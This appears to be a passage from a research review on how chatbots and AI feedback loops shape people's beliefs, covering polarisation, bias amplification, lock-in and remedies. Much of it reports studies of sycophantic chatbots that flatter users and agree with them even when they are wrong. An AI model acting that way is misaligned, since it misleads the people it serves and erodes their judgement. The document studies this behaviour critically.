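These experiments show what happens when researchers impose one-sided searches. The everyday effect is probably much smaller, because most people's own search terms are fairly neutral. In one experiment, 751 people rated caffeine and then searched with either their own term or a balanced one. With their own terms, people who had started one point more favourable finished 0.64 points more favourable on average. With the balanced term, they finished 0.55 points more favourable. Searching narrowly therefore made people hold on to their starting views a little more, but it didn't drive them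 apart. If it had, the figure would have been above one. (Random error in the first ratings also pulls the figure down, so the true amount of convergence is uncertain.)

Leung and Urminsky also didn't measure accuracy, and a belief that changes after a search doesn't necessarily become more accurate. Studies that did measure accuracy had conflicting results. In the first experiment of *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, searching online made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading story as true, and 7.2 points more likely to rate a true story as true. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, a study of misinformation about Koreans, found that searching reduced false beliefs whether or not people had been told to look for confirmation. Searching also made them feel colder towards South Korea and Koreans living in Japan,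 so being better informed didn't bring people closer together.

### Searching with a chatbot

*Generative Echo Chamber?* by Nikhil Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) is the best-known early comparison of chatbots with web search. Participants researched disputed topics using either a conventional search engine or a conversational one built on a language model. Those using the conversational system asked more questions that favoured their own view, and more still when it expressed their opinion. The systems were much weaker than current ones, but the finding is about what people ask, which may not have changed as much as the models have.

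Leung and Urminsky had 774 people read a ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) reply to one of two opposite queries. On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, the two groups' beliefs ended up about half a standard deviation apart. With Google, the gap was about the same for gas prices, smaller for crime and almost three times as large for nuclear energy. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the opposing view, which a page of search results for "nuclear energy is bad" may not do. The researchers ran the Google and ChatGPT experiments separately, so small differences between the results don't mean much.

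They later built two chatbots, one told to give the most relevant answer and the other a balanced one. Each of 793 people asked one of them how age affects thinking. Those who got balanced answers ended up with a more positive view of ageing, and they found the answers just as useful and relevant. So how one-sided a chatbot's answers are depends partly on its instructions.

In the newer experiment that Tappin describes, ChatGPT users were about as accurate as web searchers, which is mildly encouraging. Together, these studies suggest that people ask more leading questions when they use a chatbot than when they use a search engine, but they don't show that people come away from the chatbot more polarised.

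### When the system writes the answer

Feeds and search engines can only choose from what other people have already made. If nobody has written a reply to Leo's particular worry about the tram, no ranking can show him one, but a chatbot can write it in seconds. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) suggest in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that this could strengthen the feedback loop. A feed has to infer Leo's views from his clicks, but he tells a chatbot his views directly, often with his reasons. The chatbot can then fit its next answer to his last objection and, if it has a memory, carry the same assumptions into a conversation weeks later. This is a hypothesis about what the design makes possible, and nobody has shown that the loop through a chatbot has a larger effect than the loop through a feed.

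Research on feeds suggests how to test chatbots. If chatbots resemble X, removing an influence from people who have lived with it for years may show little effect, even if the influence was real. A stored memory could play the same role as a followed account, and so could a document the user carries from one conversation to the next, as one person in Moore and colleagues' chat logs did. Making the model less agreeable wouldn't delete either. A better test would start with people who had never used a chatbot, but chatbots have more than a billion users, so such people are becoming scarce and may be unusual, like the minority on X who had chosen the chronological feed.

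Evidence that a feed is slanted also isn't enough to establish that it changes opinions. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content by a third without a measurable effect, partly, they suggest, because Facebook is only one of many places where people get information. The same may be true of someone who asks a chatbot about politics once a month. It's less likely to hold for someone who discusses a private plan every evening with a chatbot and nobody else, because other sources won't bring up a plan like the baker's breakfast boxes unless she mentions it first.

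A chatbot could also shift opinion the way X did, by leaning in one direction with everybody. That would make its users more alike, and researchers would have to compare them with people who don't use it to detect the shift. Agreement with each user would instead drive users apart. Supporters and opponents of the tram would each become surer of their own view while the average stayed the same, as it did in Batista and Griffiths's derivation. Researchers would have to follow the two sides separately to detect this.

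Conlon and Schwardmann did follow them separately, and found that the default chatbot brought the two sides' choices closer together, while the more sycophantic one increased their disagreement about which side was right. But those conversations were short, and we don't yet know whether years of them would bring people together or push them apart.

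## Do errors grow as they pass between people and AI systems?

Most of the loops described so far run between one person and one system. A slower loop runs through training data. People's judgements train a system, other people learn from its answers, and what those people then write or decide helps train the next system. An error too small to notice could become large if each pass through the loop adds to it.

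### One trip around the loop

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested how errors change in one pass between people and AI systems, in a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 judgements classified 65.33% of new sets as more sad.

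Another 50 people first did the task alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's and could then change their own. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.72% in the first block of trials to 61.44% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's, so they had picked up the bias themselves rather than just copying individual answers.

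The same chain with only people did not amplify the bias. People who studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the first group. A third group, who saw the second group's answers, did not become significantly more biased. Glickman and Sharot also misled two other groups about whether the answers came from a person or an AI.

| Source of the answers | What people were told | Changed their answer when the source disagreed | "More sad" in the last block |
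|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 54.6% |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | No significant rise |

The AI label made people two to three times as likely to defer. Both the label and the classifier's more one-sided answers contributed to the bias people learned. Deferring may have been reasonable if they believed an AI would be better at the task.

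A human bias of about 3 points grew to 15 in the classifier. New users then picked up about 6 of those points, averaged over all their trials, so one pass from people to the classifier and back roughly doubled the original bias. The researchers didn't train a second classifier on the new users' answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the bias would have kept doubling.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. After viewing such images for 1.5 seconds at a time, people picked a white man as the likeliest financial manager in 38.2% of choices, up from 32.4%. The choices of people who viewed abstract patterns instead did not change significantly. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports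 that simulated AI also amplified stereotypes in several samples of adults.

Glickman and Sharot don't know how long such shifts last. However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier experiment in which people doing a simulated diagnosis task kept making a biased AI's mistakes after they stopped using the AI.

### Why a classifier exaggerates a small bias

Suppose people label 100 sets of faces as sad or happy. They correctly label the 70 easy sets, 35 as sad and 35 as happy. The other 30 are completely ambiguous, and people label 18 of them sad and 12 happy. In total, they label 53 sets sad.

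Training rewards a classifier for matching these labels. If it calls ambiguous sets sad three times in five, as people did, it matches 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 12 = 15.6 of the 30 labels on average. If it always calls them sad, it matches 18. Training therefore favours always answering "sad" for ambiguous sets, and the classifier calls 35 + 30 = 65 sets sad. The bias has grown from 3 points to 15, about as much as in the experiment.

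Glickman and Sharot checked this explanation by changing the labels. When the labels were correct except for a 3-point bias, the classifier's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random except for a 3-point bias, the classifier answered "more sad" every time. So noisy labels make the loop amplify bias. If the classifier passed on a 3-point bias unchanged and people absorbed two fifths of it, the bias would shrink to just over 1 point.

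Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, show mathematically that even the most accurate possible classifier can exaggerate in this way when categories are hard to tell apart. Removing this part of the bias would make the classifier less accurate.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the trade-off with photos of health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors. If nothing in the photos distinguishes the two groups, a classifier that always picks the likelier label will label everyone a nurse. A classifier that labels a random two thirds as nurses makes more mistakes but keeps the original proportion, so it doesn't pass a larger bias to the next system. Similarly, in the paper's text experiments, models that sampled words according to their learned probabilities were more stable than models that searched for the most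 probable wording.

Current language models can still exaggerate human biases. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other models showed a larger bias than human participants when judging people's competence from their faces. Some of the gap may come from the instructions, which told the models to rely on their instincts when unsure.

### A loop through many people

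In a single conversation, a flattering chatbot's error depends on what the user has just said. In the longer loop, it depends on what thousands of people said earlier, so it can reach someone who hasn't expressed any opinion. That person can't remove the error by starting a new chat, or correct it by asking a friend who has consulted the same system.

Each person may also find the error hard to notice in their own answers. The new users in the face experiment called about 6 more sets in every 100 sad than before. Unlike flattery, a shared error pushes everyone in the same direction, and over a million judgements this shift adds 64,000 "sad" verdicts.

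Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this process could entrench a false belief in a whole population, an outcome they call lock-in. In their mathematical model, people repeatedly make their own imperfect observations of some quantity. An AI combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result, and each person combines the report with their own observations. People treat the report as independent evidence, although their own estimates helped to produce it, so they count their evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and its next report inflates that confidence again.

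The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by two weights: the weight the AI gives each person's estimate, and the weight each person gives the AI's report. Suppose 100 bakers are estimating what share of offices would buy breakfast deliveries, and their first observations happen to be too high. With weights of 0.1 and 0.05, the product is

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

The first observations come back with half their original weight, then a quarter, and new observations soon outweigh them. If both weights double, the product is 2, so the first observations count for twice as much after each trip and 1,024 times as much after ten. New observations can't outweigh them, and the bakers become more confident in an estimate that is too high.

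Qiu and colleagues prove that the population settles on a false value whenever the product is above one, and on the truth otherwise. With 100 people, two weights just over 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But they note that people may give each opinion less weight in a summary of many than in a talk with a few friends. The model also assumes that nobody learns to correct for the double counting, which AI systems can at least partly learn to do. In a simulated loop from *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), models trained to discount repeated reports that came from an AI drifted much less.

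### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. One hundred copies played people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played an authority that read all their opinions and reported a summary. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale.

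These agents are poor substitutes for people. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared six language models with 391 people who had read Reddit comments, and no model reproduced how those people changed their minds. Agents' opinions can also converge without any interaction. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), the variance of their opinions fell by 44% when they ran alone and by 70% to 86% in groups. Instructions can also affect the results, as *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) found for a simulated rumour chain whose agents were told to be accurate, and Qiu and colleagues told their agents how much to trust the authority.

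The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers started with about 840,000 conversations from one year and measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.

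The results were stronger for three dates when a newer version of a model replaced an older one. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the six declines were statistically significant.

Even a real drop after an update wouldn't show that the loop exists. A new version may answer differently and lead people to ask different things, even if it learned nothing from earlier users' beliefs. What people write to a chatbot also doesn't always reflect what they believe.

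The data also have problems. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) write in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and automated requests. In their own sample of about 12,000 Microsoft Copilot users, individual habits hardly changed, and trends in the whole population came mostly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. Some of the lost variety on WildChat could therefore reflect a change in who was using it. However, Hicke and Tomlinson studied the kinds of task users set rather than users' values, and Qiu and colleagues had removed many automated requests. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, which seems right.

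### What holds errors back

Fresh data from outside can stop an error from growing indefinitely. Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit for systems that retrain on a growing dataset. If a training run adds at most δ to the bias already in its data, and each round brings m new labels from people and k from the model, the total increase never exceeds

δ × (m + k) / m.

If people provide one label for every three from the model, the bias can grow to at most four times what a single run would add, no matter how long the loop continues.

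*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) found that fresh data also protect against the loss of rare knowledge. Le retrained simple language models on their own output for twelve generations, starting from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The models kept 20% of their initial coverage of rarer words with no fresh text, 49% with 10% fresh text, and 86% with 50%. Some experiments may exaggerate how fast such losses occur. In *Break Step* (2026), wording rapidly lost variety only when each generation reused the same sequence of random numbers.

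Fresh data help only if they come from outside the loop. In the face experiment, people carried the classifier's bias into answers they gave before seeing its output, so their labels would no longer have been independent of the classifier. People may also stop finding things out for themselves. Le explains this with Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Suppose the effort of doing one's own research cancels out a tenth of the value of a right answer. While the AI is right more than 90% of the time, asking it is the better choice, so fewer people do research and the AI's knowledge goes out of date. Below 90%, doing research becomes the better choice again. Reliability therefore settles at 90%, and people are no better off than if everyone had done their own research.

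Disagreement among users can also help, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If as many people had been biased towards "happy" as towards "sad", the classifier would have had no overall bias to exaggerate. But an AI can weaken this protection by making people's errors more alike. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model an AI that trains on the beliefs of a majority and a minority and reports back to both. If it updates too quickly, it keeps training on opinions it has already influenced, and no range of weightings of the two groups reliably improves learning compared with having no AI. With slower updates, some weightings do. Using separate systems for different topics or communities improves learning in the model, because it keeps errors from spreading between topics.

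People who consult several AI systems get answers that are less independent than they might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models share more of their errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. That figure probably overstates how similar the models are, since an event that surprises everyone produces similar errors in all three.

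Spiro found no clear sign that these errors had spread to human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. But the test compared forecasts from just before ChatGPT's launch with forecasts from a few months after it, and was too small to detect a modest effect. The forecasters were also more accurate than the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

A system that is more accurate than its users can reduce their errors. Glickman and Sharot had 120 people estimate what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. While they worked with an algorithm that always gave the correct figure, the average error in their estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points, their estimates rose by about 2 points. By the researchers' measures, the two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the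 accurate one had influenced them more. The default chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested also reduced errors on tasks with a correct answer. Accuracy offers less protection on questions of value, which may have no agreed answer to check against.

An accurate system also gives people less reason to check its answers. Suppose one system is wrong 10% of the time and users check half its answers, while a better one is wrong 2% of the time and users check one answer in twenty. If checking always catches a mistake, the better system leaves 1.9 uncaught mistakes in every 100 answers, down from 5. Although that total is lower, users now miss 95% of the system's mistakes, and any of those can end up in the next system's training data.

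## What reduces unwarranted confidence?

Talking to an AI can also make people less sure of something false. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, following up experiments they had published in *Science* in 2024. In the earlier experiments, a chatbot argued against the theory each person had named. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, far more than corrections usually achieve, and hadn't recovered two months later.

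To find out why, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants described a theory they found convincing and their reasons for believing it. An AI model condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the chatbot. The analysis covered the 1,290 people in the first experiment and 903 in the second who started at 50 or above. Their average starting rating was about 81.

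| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First | Original method | 10.9 points |
| First | Chatbot instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Participants knew it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Chatbot instructed to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
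| Second | Original method | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the chatbot told stories and appealed to people's feelings, for example by asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Tone mattered much less, since the chatbot that only informed people worked about as well as the original despite doing far less to build rapport. People who knew the chatbot's purpose still changed their minds, so it didn't need to seem neutral either. Those who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still about 11 points among people with low trust.

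The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so tone or neutrality might still have a modest effect. In the second experiment, average confidence had fallen only to 66 after the original conversation, so if the theories were false, most of the unwarranted confidence remained.

### The same tool in both directions

The debunking chatbot presented evidence for only one side, as a flattering chatbot does, and it helped because that side was usually right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when a one-sided chatbot is often wrong. In the study, 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, discussed them with GPT-4o, and judged them again. In one version, a single AI adviser argued for an answer that the researchers had picked at random, so it was wrong about half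 the time.

| Person's first answer | Adviser's position | Right after the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed | 90% |
| Wrong | Agreed | 19% |
| Wrong | Disagreed | 75% |
| Right | Disagreed | 49% |

Disagreement led people to correct three quarters of their mistaken answers, but also to abandon half of their correct ones. Replacing a chatbot that always agrees with one that always objects would therefore not solve the problem. It would lower people's certainty, as the disagreeing chatbots did in Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, even when that certainty was warranted.

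Unwarranted confidence depends on which evidence the system selects. The random sequences in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle helped people because nobody had chosen them to fit or contradict a guess. A user can get closer to this kind of evidence by hiding her leaning from the chatbot, asking what it left out, or looking elsewhere.

### Asking without showing a leaning

If users ask a question without revealing their opinion, a chatbot can't tailor its answer to that opinion. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 debatable questions, such as whether firm pasta is better than soft. The researchers rewrote each question as statements of varying certainty and sent all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AI judges scored the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored about 24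 percentage points higher, and higher still when the user sounded convinced.

The researchers also had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it, which reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only a little. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports a much larger benefit from using the third person, so the effect may depend on the model and the task.

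Phrasing a request as a question isn't enough to prevent unwarranted agreement if the user still reveals which answer they prefer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better name, agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

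Even a neutral question can bias a model toward the option it mentions. Parikh asked about both options in every pair, so a model with consistent preferences would answer yes half the time. The models answered yes to 71% of questions like "Should I go with Luna?", so they must often have approved both names. When the question named both options and asked if Luna was better, they answered yes 31% of the time, though some of the noes may have been refusals to choose. The baker would do better to ask how signing the lease compares with staying in her old kitchen than to ask whether she should sign.

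These studies measured the models' replies, not the users' beliefs. Leung and Urminsky's work on broader search terms suggests that changing the replies would also change users' beliefs, at least a little.

### Asking for the case against

Someone who has already told a chatbot her view can ask it for the strongest argument against that view, which should bring up evidence it had left out. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach with 192 people and questions too hard for most non-experts. Participants knew that the AI, a version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%. Everyone could question it freely, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

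Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the AI was wrong but not more accurate overall, possibly because it made them less accurate when the AI was right. If accuracy rose by nine points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong, a three-point drop on the rest would cancel the gain. Looking for the opposing case therefore makes most sense when there is a particular reason to doubt the answer, such as the user having told the chatbot what they hoped to hear.

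A chatbot can easily produce objections to a good plan, so the baker shouldn't lower her estimate of the plan's chances just because it has produced some. She learns more by checking whether an objection is true. If the objection is that small offices may not have a budget for breakfast, she can call a few and ask.

### Writing down an estimate first

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people almost stopped choosing to withhold an answer when they could consult an AI. Recording an estimate before opening the chat, even if it is "no idea", gives people a starting point to compare with their later answer.

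Suppose the baker writes down on the first evening that she is 50% confident, and by the end of the week she is 90% confident. Her odds have gone from 1:1 to 9:1. To justify that change, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of nine, which she can look for in the week's conversations. The note makes an unexplained rise easier to spot, though it doesn't make the chatbot less agreeable.

According to a review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to a judgement before they see an AI's recommendation reduces uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations do. But three techniques of this general kind failed in a study of 373 people's psychiatric risk assessments. The evidence for committing first comes mostly from single decisions, and *AI Watchdog* identifies no test against manipulation in longer conversations.

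Committing to an answer early can also make people stubborn. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke warn in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that people may interpret the AI's answer in light of their own first prediction. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of accepting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Participants had heard that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but their own final answers were right about half the time. A written estimate should therefore be treated as a record, not a position to defend. It should also stay out of the chat, where the chatbot could agree with it.

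### Finding a source that hasn't seen the view

Another way to get an independent answer is to ask a person or model that doesn't know which answer the user wants. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to disputes. The researchers showed models both sides and asked which they would take. Some prompts identified one side as the user's and added an instruction, such as to ignore this or to answer as if the model didn't know it. The blinded version labelled the two sides only with letters. Blinding reduced sycophancy, and a user can imitate it by describing both sides in the third person in a new chat.

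Asking a chatbot about a dispute without saying which person you are works only if the chatbot has no memory of earlier conversations and the description is fair. If a woman calls herself "A" but leaves out what she said to "B", her account is still slanted. Another person who knows the facts can correct the slant, provided she asks for their opinion before giving her own.

Looking up an AI's answer afterwards doesn't reliably reduce unwarranted confidence. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people read an AI's long answers, researched them online, and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Although the web pages were independent of the AI's answers, having read those answers may have influenced what people looked for and how they interpreted it.

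### Checking predictions against outcomes

Events provide the most independent evidence, but people don't easily become better calibrated by watching them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites studies in which telling people after each judgement whether they had been right did not improve their calibration. Training that worked usually combined expert instruction with a summary of each person's errors, which often required 100 or more judgements. Someone who keeps a list of predictions should therefore group them by confidence and check, for example, how many of her 90% claims came true.

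The same paper reports an experiment on whether an AI could teach calibration more cheaply. Three hundred novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were closer to 50% than its accuracy warranted. A second group saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, usually close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

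Only the group with the cautious AI, which understated its own reliability, became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from roughly 25 percentage points to 20. Accuracy rose by three or four points in all three groups, so better knowledge of cells can't explain the difference. Participants seem mainly to have learned to avoid extreme answers.

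This is unusually direct evidence because the researchers measured people's calibration after the AI was removed. But the AI's probabilities didn't depend on what participants thought, so the experiment doesn't show that a cautious chatbot would still teach calibration if it also flattered its users.

### Warning people

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a much simpler remedy in September 2026. In the study, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that usually argued against their initial view. Some first read a short warning that such systems can have instructions to persuade and may present evidence selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. Naming the side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. General trust in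 AI did not fall significantly.

Warning people that a chatbot may flatter them did not clearly reduce their confidence in one study. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective than people who saw no banner, but they felt about as much in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right they felt. The study also had no group with a neutral chatbot, so we don't know how much the chatbot's agreement affected people in the first place.

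A warning about a persuader probably affects people differently from a warning about a partner who agrees with them. The first gives them an excuse to keep their opinion, while taking the second seriously means giving up some welcome support. People may also accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. Participants who saw the banner felt just as understood and cared for, and those feelings may be part of how agreement influences people.

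The topic is less likely to explain why the warning banner failed, because Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues cite another study in which warnings did not prevent overconfidence after sycophantic conversations about politics. The wording might matter more, since their banner never mentioned selective evidence. Chandra and colleagues' simulations of suspicious users showed that even a user who fully understands the problem may not be safe from it.

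### Changing the model

Developers can also try to train models not to flatter users. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early attempt, in which researchers trained Google's PaLM models on artificial examples where the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. Afterwards, the models repeated users' opinions less often. The training worked best when the researchers removed claims that the model couldn't correctly identify as true or false, presumably because a model can't learn to put the truth above the user's opinion if it can't identify the truth.

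Passing a test for sycophancy doesn't prove that the problem is gone. Parikh found that many newer models agree less when a user adds "right?" to a claim, but agree more when the user states the same preference without "right?". These models may have learned to resist a particular phrase.

Fewer studies measure how a franker model affects its users. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people's confidence fell in 13.9% of conversations with the accuracy-first chatbot and in 3.6% with the default, although the average change in confidence didn't differ significantly. The study can't show whether the drops were warranted, because a question like whether a four-day week should be standard has no correct answer. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) used a quiz with correct answers, and people who had worked with a less sycophantic chatbot moved away from more of their wrong beliefs than people who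 had used a more sycophantic one.

Showing users evidence on both sides is the approach that has been most clearly tested for its effect on their confidence. In the other version of Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' study, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides of each COVID-19 claim, and the participant could question both. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70%, whereas with the single adviser it fell from 61% to 60%.

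The researchers also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after the debates, only slightly better than that, and 0.335 after talking to the single adviser, which is worse. Both groups were still overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

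The single adviser was wrong more than half the time in these sessions, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a debate over an ordinary chatbot. When Recchia and colleagues used a more reliable AI, arguments for both sides gave no such advantage.

### What the remedies cost

Making a model less likely to give in to users can also make it less responsive to good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving in to unsupported pressure from changing an answer when the user supplies a real reason, and finds that several methods that reduced the first also reduced the second. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggest why. Models also revise their answers when information comes from sources other than the user, and the internal components involved overlap with those involved in deferring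 to the user. If the baker reports that twelve offices have paid deposits, a chatbot trained never to change its answer might keep telling her that demand is unproven.

Users can overcorrect too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares prompts that make people stop and think about an AI's work. It counts needless doubts about sound work as well as missed errors. If it counted only missed errors, a prompt that made people suspicious of everything would look like a success. Frankness can also reduce users' trust in a chatbot, as it did in Naveed and Fain's study.

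Finally, a chatbot that looks for flaws in a user's account could harm people who need support. Someone who is grieving or leaving a violent partner may be right to want validation. Naveed and Fain's tests also suggest that cutting validation is a crude way to improve judgement. The accuracy-first version validated users in 50% of replies, compared with 78% for the default, and accepted their assumptions without question much less often. But when the researchers presented the same conflict from each side in turn, it still told both parties they were in the right in 19% of cases, compared with 25% for the default.

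Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues propose that chatbots ask questions to help people think a conflict through before taking a side. A chatbot could acknowledge that a quarrel was painful and ask what the other person would say about it. This might support the user without endorsing their version of events, but the researchers tested only warning labels.
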